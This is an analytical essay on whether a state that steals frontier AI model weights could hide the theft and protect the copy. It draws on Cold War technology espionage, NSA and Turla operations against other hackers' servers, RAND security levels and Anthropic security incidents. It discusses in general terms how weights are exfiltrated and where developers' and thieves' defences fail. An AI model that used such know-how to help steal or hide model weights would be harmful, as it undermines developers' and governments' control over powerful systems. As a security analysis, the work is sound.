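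In July 1981, at a private meeting around the Ottawa economic summit, President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source and offered him the material, which reached the CIA through Vice President Bush. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States use the list of unmet requests to supply Line X with faulty goods that would pass inspection and fail later. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the plan. Weiss lists altered computer chips that reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, defective plans for chemical plants and a tractor factory, and misleading information about stealth aircraft. He expected the scheme to work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen.

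Weiss was describing the success of his own idea, so his account warrants some caution. The best-known part of the story, a huge explosion in Siberia, comes from a William Safire column that the Taipei Times (2004) reprinted. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion.

The CIA's deputy director also toured Europe to warn NATO governments and their intelligence services. About 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were then expelled or compromised, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed. Vetrov had already been caught because of a crime unrelated to his spying. At about the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park and wounded a woman. The investigation uncovered his work for France, and he was executed in 1983. Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov was a CIA plant meant to test him, and in 1985 he dismissed the head of the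 French service. Weiss thinks the suspicion was mistaken.

### Where the two programmes leaked

Line X served many ministries, yet it took longer to come to light than the atomic spying, which suggests that wide use was not the main danger. The first report on the British bomb project reached Moscow in September 1941, and Gardner read a cable about the bomb about five years later. Line X ran for eleven years before anyone in the West had documents on it. Both times the decisive leak came from the collecting side, through people in the spy networks, cables to Moscow and an officer of Directorate T. Kurchatov could keep the secret from his own designers, but he could do nothing about cables that Soviet intelligence had already sent.

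Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and we know about both because they leaked. Some information also came out through the end users, as the German letters and the diverted computers show. Line X's many customers probably also made Vetrov more damaging. They sent in requests and expected results, so somebody had to keep track of thousands of items, and a spy in that job could hand over an outline of the whole programme. Wide use may therefore increase the damage one traitor can do more than it increases the number of traitors.

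Both cases also show how Western governments detected the thefts, but neither involves another state stealing a usable copy from Moscow. Weights are more exposed to that second kind of theft than most of what the Soviet Union stole, because every cluster that runs a stolen model holds all of it, whereas a factory with the plans for one turbine could leak only those plans. A sealed site should therefore do a good deal to prevent onward leakage, but it does much less to prevent detection, because the hackers who took the weights, their superiors and their messages all remain outside it.

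### A sealed site in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief that chooses secrecy. The scenario is fiction written as a forecast, so it can be used to test the logic of a sealed site but not to show that one would work. In mid-2026 China merges its AI companies' research and starts a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a giant data centre and secure housing for the researchers. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is inside the zone, cut off from outside networks and divided into compartments.

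The zone does not help hide the theft. One of the company's AI systems detects the unusual transfer early that morning, and the company tells the White House. Dean, who wrote the scenario's security supplement, says only that the US government finds out within a month. In both accounts, the evidence comes from the victim's network, before China has had time to run the model.

Secrecy slows China surprisingly little in the scenario. By August its researchers have deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but they advance at only half the American pace, which the scenario attributes mainly to a shortage of chips. Secrecy makes the shortage slightly worse, since China leaves chips at poorly protected sites out of the project for fear of American hackers. Dean expects each country's leading project to cut the staff with access to its important research secrets to between 100 and 300 during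 2027, partly because AI does more of the research. If he is right that AI will reduce the need for staff, sealing a site will become easier as models improve.

If ChinaTalk is right about how much computing power Chinese users access remotely, the real China of 2026 is much less centralised than the imaginary one. But the imaginary zone has to be enormous because China also uses it to develop new models. A thief that only wanted to run the stolen model could seal off a few thousand chips.

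Timing is a bigger problem for the thief. Dean assumes that, at the peak, about 1 per cent of the Chinese project's insiders are passing secrets to the United States, and that China removes the last of them only in May 2027, three months after the theft. He does not expect the project to be able to protect its weights against the most capable states until late that year. By then the Americans are several models ahead, and the copy of Agent-2 has lost much of its value.

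## What spies have taken from other spies, and where they got in

Stolen weights would probably pass through command servers abroad and the hackers' own computers on their way to a cluster. A rival intelligence service could break in at any of these points. The weights would pass through the servers and the hackers' computers only once, but they would stay on the cluster for as long as the state used the model. Intelligence services have stolen from one another's hacking operations often enough to give some idea of how far along this route outsiders get.

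Much of the evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took from the NSA in 2013. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* published hundreds of pages of them on 17 January 2015 (EFF 2015). Most of the other evidence comes from security companies.

### Data in transit

The NSA seems to have preferred tapping other hackers' traffic wherever that was enough. *NSA Summaries*, Parsons's catalogue of the leaked files, describes slides from 2011 or later on fourth-party collection. According to the slides, the agency's hackers stayed in a foreign service's systems only until tapping alone could supply the data.

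By January 2008, staff at Menwith Hill, an NSA station in northern England, had noticed that the Kurdistan Democratic Party was recording keystrokes in Iraqi internet cafés and had got into at least one computer at Iraq's foreign ministry. The staff collected what the party was stealing, including passwords, phone numbers and documents that they might never have got through ordinary interception.

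By October 2012 the station and its British and Canadian colleagues were doing the same to hackers whose system they called INTOLERANT. The hackers were stealing from Indian diplomats and the Indian navy, a European envoy for Afghanistan, Uighur activists and the Tibetan government in exile. The agencies believed a state was behind the hackers but could not determine which one. A service that intercepted stolen weights this way could get a working copy without knowing who the thief was.

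*Is there fifth party collection*, an undated exchange on the NSA's internal forum, describes two more cases. The answers are staff recollections, and some are deliberately vague. One writer recalled that another actor was having great success against a target the NSA also wanted, using a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The NSA captured the exploit, apparently from tapped traffic, and repurposed it.

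A contributor from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, seemed to recall an older case from the 1970s, in which a GCHQ station intercepted the encrypted messages of one country's internal security service. When GCHQ broke the cipher, it found messages that this service had intercepted from its counterpart in a neighbouring country, some of which contained the neighbour's own domestic wiretaps. GCHQ was tapping a state's internal communications, so interception can reach beyond command servers. A thief state that sends weights between its own cities over long-distance lines exposes them to the same kind of interception, which it can avoid by moving them on disks under guard.

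### Command servers

In July 2009, while examining malicious files that hackers had sent to US Defense Department staff, NSA analysts found the address of the hackers' command server. The agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gained access to the server's traffic and was still collecting it in April 2011, according to an internal newsletter (NSA 2011). Chinese hackers were also using the server against the United Nations, so the NSA could read the instructions they sent to their malware and sometimes the documents they had stolen. The NSA's United Nations analysts issued three reports based on this material.

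The hackers had created the lead by running operations against both the United Nations and the Defense Department through one machine. A thief after model weights could avoid that mistake by setting up servers only for that theft, although reusing servers it already had would be more convenient.

The longest answer on the NSA forum concerns South Korea. Its writer had worked on South Korea's hacking programme the year before, when the NSA had almost no access to North Korea. Some North Korean officials had South Korean malware on their computers, so the NSA broke into the points where the malware delivered its data and took the data. A few of the officials worked in North Korea's own hacking programme. The NSA did not want to depend on a service it did not trust, so it then stepped up its own efforts against the North, and the South Korean material helped it get in.

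This case is more worrying for a thief state than the United Nations one. The NSA obtained information from computers used by officials of one of the most closed states in the world, without having to infect those computers itself. If one rival service gets malware onto a laboratory's network, a second may be able to take whatever the first sends out, so a single breach could give both services a copy of the weights.

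Outsiders sometimes find signs of such break-ins without learning who was responsible. Researchers at Kaspersky obtained a disk image of the main server of an espionage group called NetTraveler. The server held the scripts the group used to control its malware, along with a backdoor (a hidden way in) that somebody else appeared to have installed. The backdoor ran any code sent to it without requiring a password, so anyone else who found it could have used it too. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu concluded that an outsider had wanted lasting access to the group's servers or stolen data, since NetTraveler's operators already controlled the machine and did not need a backdoor. They could not say who the outsider was or what it had taken.

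Guerrero-Saade and Raiu also describe a case in which the intruder apparently wanted to identify the hackers. In March 2014 someone briefly altered the login page through which a group called Crouching Yeti managed its victims, adding an unnoticeable one-pixel image that loaded from an address in China. Whenever an operator opened the page, their browser would contact that address and reveal where they were connecting from. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu think the address belonged to another hacked machine, used in a crude attempt to blame China. An onlooker who suspects a theft of weights could try the same trick on a command server long after the thieves had moved the weights elsewhere.

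### Turla and the Iranian hackers

Turla, a Russian group, carried out the two best-documented operations. The US government attributes Turla to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* counts at least six other groups whose tools or servers Turla used over seven years. Turla has also targeted the places where other hackers store stolen data.

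In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published warnings about two pieces of malware, Neuron and Nautilus, that it had seen Turla use. After further work, NCSC and NSA (2019) concluded that both tools were very likely Iranian and that their Iranian owners almost certainly did not know Turla had them. On some infected machines, many of them in the Middle East, the malware had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla had later connected to the malware. The malware accepted only encrypted commands, so Turla must have had the keys.

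Turla first tried the Iranian tools on victims it had already infected with its own malware, then used the tools on new victims. It also logged in to an Iranian group's control panels and instructed the computers of the group's victims to download Turla's software. The victims in the region included military establishments, government departments, scientific organisations and universities.

It gained deeper access by planting malware in what the two agencies call the Iranians' "operational infrastructure". From there it copied directory listings, files and keystroke logs that recorded the Iranian operators' activity. This gave it lists of current victims, credentials for the Iranian servers and the code needed to build its own versions of the tools.

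Judging by the keystroke logs, Turla seems to have reached machines the operators were typing on. But hackers often work through rented computers, and the agencies don't say where the machines were or when Turla got in. The logs are therefore weak evidence that Turla entered an Iranian government network.

The NCSC and NSA infer that Turla also lacked a full record of where the Iranians had installed one of their backdoors, because it scanned for that backdoor at addresses in at least 35 countries. A log recovered from a single victim listed more than 3,500 addresses. Someone who broke into a hacking unit that had stolen weights might likewise find evidence of the theft but not the files, or learn which laboratory had received them without being able to break into its network.

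### Turla and the Pakistani hackers

In the second operation, Turla broke into 33 command servers belonging to a Pakistan-based group that spies mainly on Afghanistan and India. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network company Lumen, and Microsoft published their findings together in December 2024. Lumen dates the first entry to December 2022 and Microsoft to November 2022. Turla was still active on the servers in late November 2024. Microsoft does not know how Turla got in.

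Lumen noticed the operation when it saw traffic between eleven of the Pakistani group's servers and the same three rented machines, which came from a hosting provider the group had not been known to use. Microsoft confirmed that the machines belonged to Turla. Contact lasted about three weeks with one of the eleven servers and nearly 22 months with another.

In Afghanistan, Turla used the Pakistani malware to install its own on government computers, including some at the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate. In India, it mostly left the victims alone and installed its software on the Pakistani servers, including some that held data stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Microsoft suggests that Moscow may have had political reasons for restraint in India, or that different parts of the FSB may cover the two countries. It also says it may have missed some activity.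 Turla's access to the stolen Indian data and the NSA's reading of the United Nations documents are the closest known matches to a rival taking stolen weights from the thief.

A service that steals from another can also benefit from work it could not easily do itself. From December 2022 to March 2023, the Pakistani group appears to have taken large amounts of data from several Indian government bodies using devices that someone has to plug in or place nearby. It ran the server for these devices from two machines, and Turla was in contact with both during 2023. Lumen does not say that Turla got this data. But if a thief state had to recruit an employee of an AI company to get the weights out, a rival already on the thief's servers would not need to recruit one.

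According to Lumen, Turla had moved from the servers to the Pakistani operators' workstations by April 2023. The evidence is the timing of network connections. On 4 May, a computer at a Pakistani internet address was connected to one of the operators' command servers for about four and a half hours. For nearly two of those hours, the same address was also in contact with a machine that Turla used to control its malware. Other Pakistani addresses later made similar connections. Lumen suspects that Turla exploited the trust between the command server and the computer its operator logged in from.

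Lumen lists credentials, knowledge of the group's tools and data from earlier operations as things Turla "potentially" acquired from the workstations. It is more confident that two of the malware families Turla used in 2024 came from them. Judging by their IP addresses, these machines were in the group's home country, unlike those in the Iranian case, but they were on connections that reached the open internet.

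### The 2009 entry and the F-35 data

The NSA reached a similar point in China more than thirteen years earlier. Its target was a group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR, which had stolen over 2,500 files from two defence contractors. In late October 2009, according to the Washington Free Beacon, the agency got into one of the group's virtual machines, a simulated computer running on a real one. The NSA linked the machine to the Third Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, then China's nearest equivalent to the NSA.

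Parsons adds that the NSA believed the machine was the team leader's and that it broke into several others, both virtual and physical. It took the names of future targets, data from victims, new tools and their source code, and enough personal detail to profile the leader. It is less clear how the agency reached these machines. Parsons interprets ARROWECLIPSE, the codename for the source of the leads, as an unidentified third party whose data the NSA was collecting. Electrospaces' *NSA's TAO Division Codewords* lists it as the NSA's own operation against the group, which would mean the agency broke in directly, without a third party.

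News reports tend to combine this story with the theft of data on the F-35, an American stealth fighter, but the F-35 material comes from a separate set of undated slides that *Der Spiegel* published at the same time. The NSA (2015) states in those slides that Chinese hackers acquired detailed engine schematics, including methods for cooling gases and heat maps of the rear deck, as well as the number and types of modules in the aircraft's radar. It estimates the total theft from this and other military programmes at 50 terabytes.

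The published documents don't show that the NSA learned this from the team leader's machine. The slides also report about 1,600 penetrated computers, at least 600,000 compromised accounts, and a cost of more than $100 million to assess the damage and rebuild networks. American investigators could have gathered all of that from the victims' own systems. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

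The F-35 case does show that hackers could move large volumes of data by the early 2010s. The fifty terabytes they took equals 25 copies of a two-terabyte model, but they took it from American networks and in many separate intrusions. No published account of one spy service stealing from another gives a volume close to that, and most of the items these accounts list, such as passwords, documents and source code, are far smaller than a file of weights.

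### Inside the home network

Fewer cases involve a state's own networks, where a cluster would sit. Besides the GCHQ recollection and the North Korean officials' computers, Dutch and Israeli services got into networks in Russia and warned Washington. Most of the other evidence concerns government and research networks with no known connection to hacking.

China has made two such accusations against the NSA. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the agency of attacking the National Time Service Center, the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that keeps the country's official time. The ministry traced the operation back to 25 March 2022 and said China had foiled it. Earlier in 2025, The Washington Times (2025) described how Chinese security companies and a government computer-virus centre had identified suspected American hackers inside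 Chinese networks in 2022. The investigators studied when the intruders worked, what they typed and the mistakes they made.

Beijing has an interest in publicising American hacking, so its accusations should be treated with caution. If they are accurate, they are more relevant to stolen weights than another hacked command server would be, because a state research institute could plausibly house a cluster. But an institute's office computers are much easier to get into than an isolated machine, and neither report establishes that the NSA reached one.

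Turla has also shown that it can stay hidden on a government's own machines. *Russian hackers compromised government email servers to steal NATO, EU correspondence* (Antoniuk, November 2026) reports findings by the Slovak security company ESET about servers in Romania and Kazakhstan. The malware hid inside the mail program's normal processes, left little on disk and avoided outside servers that defenders could find and block. Lumen caught the Pakistani operation by spotting contact with such servers, so it might well have missed this one. Unlike a mail server, though, a cluster does not have to accept messages from the internet.

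### How near the weights these entries come

The table lists the cases in which one party got into another's hacking or interception, roughly in order of depth.

| Watcher | Watched | Point of entry | Duration | What it took | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Kurdistan Democratic Party | Data in transit | Under way by January 2008 | Passwords, contacts, documents | Leak, 2015 |
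| NSA, GCHQ and Canada's service | Unidentified hackers | Data in transit | Under way by October 2012 | Diplomatic, naval and activists' data | Leak, 2015 |
| GCHQ | Unnamed security service | Its internal messages | Unknown, 1970s | Another country's intercepted messages | Leak, 2015 |
| NSA | Chinese hackers | Command server | July 2009 to at least April 2011 | Instructions, United Nations documents | Leak, 2015 |
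| NSA | South Korea's hackers | Points where malware delivered data | Unknown | Data from North Korean officials | Leak, 2015 |
| Unknown | Crouching Yeti | Control panel | Briefly, March 2014 | Perhaps operators' addresses | Kaspersky researchers, 2017 |
| Unknown | NetTraveler | Main server | Unknown | Unknown | Kaspersky researchers, 2017 |
| Turla | Iranian hackers | Control panels, then operational machines | Unknown | Files, keystroke logs, credentials, code | NCSC and NSA, 2019 |
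| Turla | Pakistani hackers | 33 command servers, then workstations | Late 2022 to November 2024 | Malware, probably credentials and stolen data | Lumen Black Lotus Labs and Microsoft, 2024 |
| NSA | Chinese military hackers | Team leader's virtual machine | From October 2009 | Source code, tools, victims' data, targets | Leak, 2015 |

Much of the list is servers outside the home country, and weights would not stay on them for long. At 100 megabits a second, two terabytes would take just under two days to pass through. A careful thief might send them at a tenth of that speed to attract less attention, which would take nearly three weeks. A rival would need access to the right server during that time, would have to copy almost the whole file, and would need the key if the thief encrypted it.

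Spies have stayed on other spies' servers long enough to make this possible. The NSA collected from the Chinese server for at least 21 months, about as long as Turla's longest known stay on a Pakistani one. Microsoft found that Turla's tools sometimes arrived on a machine at about the time the Pakistani group began using it. Renting a clean server for the weights therefore doesn't protect a thief if someone is already watching the people who rent it.

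The break-ins to operators' computers also matter because hackers are among the most likely users of a stolen model and often neglect to defend their own machines. If a unit like the Pakistani one used a stolen model in its daily work, an intruder recording its keystrokes could read the questions its operators typed and perhaps steal their passwords for the model. The intruder could then question the model and might recognise whose it was, but would still not have the weights. These cases therefore support the argument about detection better than the argument about leakage.

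These cases can't establish a success rate, because passive collection is nearly invisible from outside and services do not announce their failures. The known successes could come from twenty attempts or from two thousand. The sources are also skewed. The leaked files cover one agency and its closest partners up to 2013, and the NSA newsletter presented the United Nations case to staff as a success story. For later years, the public depends on what Western companies and governments notice and choose to publish, which may explain why a Russian group appears so often.

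Few deep entries are known, partly because a network company can see traffic that crosses the internet but cannot see into a closed military or research network. The owner of that network may never discover a break-in and usually has little reason to publicise one, although China has lately begun to do so. The cases that do become public take years to emerge. The public learned in 2015 what the NSA had been doing on the Chinese server since 2009, and Turla had been on the Pakistani servers for about two years before Lumen and Microsoft published their findings. If a rival copied stolen weights in 2026, the first public account might not appear until 2028 or well into the 2030s.

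## Whether the thief is easier to rob than the original developer

A rival intelligence service that wants a particular frontier model can try to steal it from the company that built it or from the state that has already stolen it. There is a fair amount of public information about how well the companies guard their weights. The evidence about the thief state's security is a handful of leaks and spy cases, most of them Chinese, and none of them involves a stolen model.

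### RAND's scale

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the strongest class of operation that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Who runs them | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
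| 3 | Organised crime and insiders | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Standard state operations | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | The most capable states, a handful of times | 8 |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several classes. An agency that sends the same malicious email to a thousand companies is making a low-level attack, even if it is capable of more advanced ones. RAND thinks the most capable countries can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for reaching the top security level, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge.

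The levels differ partly in how long a thief needs to get the weights out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to slow covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which would move a developer from level 3 towards level 4.

RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, eight of which it considers feasible only for state operations. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the last two. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Any comparison between a company and a state therefore relies on the part of the scale where the experts agreed least.

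### The developers in late 2026

RAND's reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems, which is an obvious weakness in the reviews. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports their findings. According to Faisal, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-day exploits, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

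Anthropic had drawn much the same line before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy as covering attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. In that policy, Anthropic expected that stopping states from stealing the weights would take a higher standard. The company therefore does not claim to be able to stop a state that specifically targets it.

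An incident in April 2026 took far less skill. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for general use, so it announced a limited release to eight large companies and about 40 other organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The group then used the model regularly but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape notice.

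Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's systems, and the group could only query the model, so the incident is weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights. It does show how many outsiders a developer has to trust even when it restricts a model, since each tester brings its own staff, contractors and passwords. A thief state doesn't have to trust these outsiders because it doesn't need outside testers.

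Anthropic has since tightened its security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company cut standing access to the systems that hold weights and blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default. Blocking outbound traffic matters a good deal when the files are terabytes in size. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to at least January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as wanting time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the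 decision.

Six weeks will not make the company safe from a determined state. RAND expects some level 5 measures to take years, and in 2024 it judged that level 5 could not be reached without new technology and probably help from government security agencies. Even level 4 requires giving up much more convenience and productivity than level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal cites, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. For now, it looks as though a capable state could rob a leading developer if it tried hard, though doing so is getting harder.

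### Why the thief may be softer

A state that can break into a frontier developer employs good hackers, but they may be bad at defending networks. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu call talent in attack and defence "non-transferable". In their experience, the people who run hacking campaigns are often as careless about the security of their own machines as their victims are, and they monitor their command servers no better than anyone else. Success makes this worse, because a government that likes the results asks for more, often without providing more people or time, and the hackers make more mistakes.

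Lumen offers two more specific reasons. It believes that hackers go without modern security software because the software reports suspicious programs to the company that sells it, and so may hand over the hackers' own malware. Lumen notes that hackers have exposed unknown exploits and tools this way. It also suspects that hackers add to the danger by deleting logs, which leaves less evidence for the police but also makes it harder for the hackers to detect anyone who has broken in. Turla's two years on the Pakistani servers fit this explanation, although Lumen has not measured it.

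Neither argument applies easily to a data centre. The engineers who run a cluster aren't trying to hide from security companies, and they can keep their logs. They can also buy security software from a domestic supplier that answers to the same government. The weak point is the hacking unit, which holds the weights briefly after the theft and may later use the model.

China's private contractors are another weak point. In February 2024, an unknown person posted more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for the Chinese police, intelligence services and armed forces. The files included staff chats, contracts, product manuals and lists of foreign targets. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, and alleged that the company billed customers between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. A similar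 leak from a company that had stolen model weights could easily reveal the theft, because staff chats and invoices would record the work. But the i-Soon files were documents rather than anything like model weights. Nobody has shown how they got out, and a disgruntled employee is as plausible a source as a foreign intelligence service.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret software keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz warned the company. Wiz did not report finding any model weights, which DeepSeek publishes anyway. But the lapse suggests that a likely host for a stolen model could have excellent AI researchers and still neglect basic security.

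In September 2025, more than 500 GB of source code, work logs and internal messages leaked online from Geedge Networks, which builds censorship systems, and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This is the most relevant leak in terms of size, because a sensitive Chinese programme with ties to a state institute lost about as much data as a compressed trillion-parameter model contains. In November 2025, reports described another leak, from the security company Knownsec, that included hacking tools and records of foreign targets.

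These cases show that Chinese contractors and AI companies can be careless, but not that they are more careless than American ones. Fireworks and Mercor, both American, also had breaches. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security, citing press reports about hacking tools that the NSA and the CIA lost. If those agencies could lose some of their most sensitive software, a thief state's official secrecy doesn't guarantee that it can keep stolen weights secure.

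### Why the thief may be harder

A developer earns its money by connecting its models to the internet, and RAND thinks off-the-shelf products cannot protect an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. A thief state has no public customers, so it can keep the model off the internet, on a state network or at a sealed site, if it accepts the inconvenience. RAND's security level 5 calls for an isolated network, supervised access, protection equal to that for top-secret material, and hardware and software from extremely reliable suppliers. A large state already has military networks, guards and vetting procedures, and China also has its own chip maker. A thief state's security services can also help directly, whereas a company would have to ask for their help.

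States also know more about who is attacking them than AI developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. A state may learn of a new Russian technique from its spies in Moscow, while a company may not learn of it until a security firm publishes it.

Chinese law also discourages insiders from talking. The revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers any documents or data that bear on national security. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, restricts the jobs and foreign travel of people who have left secret posts. An American AI researcher can move to a competitor and immediately discuss the old job, within the limits of a contract, while a Chinese engineer who talked about a stolen model would risk prison or worse.

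The best-known example of Chinese counterintelligence is the destruction of the CIA's network in China. *The New York Times* reported in 2017, citing former American officials, that China killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 altogether. *Foreign Policy* later put the number killed at about 30. Some American investigators suspected a traitor, while others thought the Chinese had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with its sources. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China defence secrets and received a 19-year sentence, but his case did not settle how much of the damage he had caused.

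Human sources matter most where hackers can't get in from outside, so an isolated cluster is considerably safer once the CIA has lost a network of them. But the CIA must have been able to recruit those sources despite the country's severe laws against spying. The agency has also had more than a decade to rebuild, and in July 2023 its director, William Burns, said publicly that it had made progress.

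Another case suggests that severe punishment does not always prevent leaks. In 2016, Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a former technician at a cryptography institute, to death for selling some 150,000 secret documents to a foreign power, apparently from 2002 to 2011. The figures come from the Chinese government, which had an interest in frightening others, but if they are even roughly right, one man supplied a foreign service for nine years from the kind of institute that might be trusted with stolen weights.

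How hard the thief is to rob therefore depends on where it keeps the model. A copy at a sealed military site, with few staff and no outside line, is probably harder to steal than the original at a company near level 3. A copy at a commercial laboratory or a contractor like i-Soon loses most of the state's advantages and may be at least as easy to steal as the original. If the state keeps copies at both kinds of site, the model is only as well protected as the copy at the weaker one.

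### The cheapest adequate route

An intelligence service considers more than security when it chooses between targets. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu use the term "reasonable attainable-access potential" for whether a service can get into a target by reasonable means. The service weighs this against what it stands to gain, and takes the easiest route that will do the job. They offer no formula, but they list questions the service is likely to ask: whether it already has an exploit that works on the target's machines and malware that runs on them, whether it has collected a password somewhere, whether a telephone or hosting company can provide a way in, and whether an allied service is already inside.

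RAND also points out that a state reuses its tools, so one more operation may cost it much less than developing the attack from nothing, which is the figure people often use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to rob the developer would cost a rival $10 million and have a one in five chance of success, for an average of $50 million per success. An attempt on the thief's cluster at the same price, with a one in twenty chance, would average $200 million per success. But if the rival already had malware inside the institute that received the weights, the attempt might cost only $1 million more. Even at one in twenty, the average would fall to $20 million, and the thief would become the better target although its security was no weaker than before.

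Without such a head start, the developer is easier to rob by most of those checks. It uses common commercial software that many intelligence services already have exploits for, and it has thousands of employees and contractors whose passwords may be for sale. A cluster of Huawei chips on a closed network is an unusual target that might require expensive new tools.

The developer also has more worth stealing. It has its newest model, while the thief's copy becomes more outdated over time. The rival might also get some of the developer's research methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads. The rival could get little from the thief that the developer lacks, except versions of the model without safety training or adapted to Chinese chips.

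Above all, everyone knows that OpenAI and Anthropic have frontier models, whereas a rival has to find out that the thief has one. Until then, the rival can't plan to steal the weights and could only find them by chance while spying on the institute for other reasons. A second thief would therefore usually do better to start with the original developer.

Two things could make the thief a better target than the developer. If the developer discovers the first theft, it will close the route the thief used and probably several others, so the next theft will be harder. America's allies also have a political reason to prefer the thief. A French or Japanese intelligence service caught robbing an American company would damage an important alliance. It would risk much less by taking the same model from China, which could hardly complain in public without admitting how it got the weights.

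### Who wants a copy and who wants to know

The table assumes that China is the thief. Its judgements of motive are estimates, and its judgements of skill draw only on public cases.

| Party | What it mainly wants | Skill shown in public | Likely choice for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To know of the theft | Very high, including against Chinese hackers | Needs none |
| Close US allies | To know of the theft, unless they lose access to American models | High for several of them | The thief, for political reasons |
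| Russia | A copy | High, especially against other hackers | The developer, unless it is already inside the thief's networks |
| Iran and North Korea | A copy | Considerable, but with little public evidence against Chinese state networks | The developer |
| India and Vietnam | A copy, and knowledge of China's abilities | Some operations against Chinese targets | Uncertain |

The United States has the best record of breaking into the thief state's networks and the least need for the weights. Besides the 2009 entry into a Chinese military hacker's machine, the NSA broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters, as *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014 from Snowden's files. Huawei is now a likely supplier or host of the thief's cluster. But the NSA had lawful access to Mythos Preview by April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, so it had no reason to steal the model from anyone.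 *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, relays reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the agency for offensive operations, presumably against China and Iran. If those reports are right, people who know Anthropic's models well are working with the hackers most likely to come across a stolen one.

The home government would learn what China can now do and how large America's lead still is. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. A government that knew of the theft could stop planning around a lead it no longer had, and could press the developer to find the hole in its security.

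Allies that can use American models legally want much the same thing, but their access depends on Washington. According to CFR, a US government order made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models in June 2026. Access returned within weeks, but a longer ban would give friendly governments with capable intelligence services a reason to want their own copy.

States without a frontier model have the stronger motive to take the weights, and Russia looks like the most serious candidate. The Russian hacking group Turla has spent years collecting from other countries' hackers, so it might come across a Chinese theft without looking for one. Iran seems less capable, since its own hackers were among Turla's victims. North Korea spends heavily on hacking for a poor country, roughly $400 million to $800 million a year according to estimates in RAND's study. Neither Iran nor North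 Korea has publicly shown that it can get deep into the Chinese state's networks. Both also depend on Beijing's goodwill, and they would be risking it for a model they may not have enough chips to use widely.

India and Vietnam have more reason to spy on China and less to lose by it. In 2020, the security company FireEye reported that hackers it linked to Vietnam had sent malicious emails to China's emergency management ministry and the government of Wuhan, seeking information about Covid-19. The report showed that the hackers tried to get in, but not that they succeeded, and even reading officials' email would fall far short of copying a model off a cluster.

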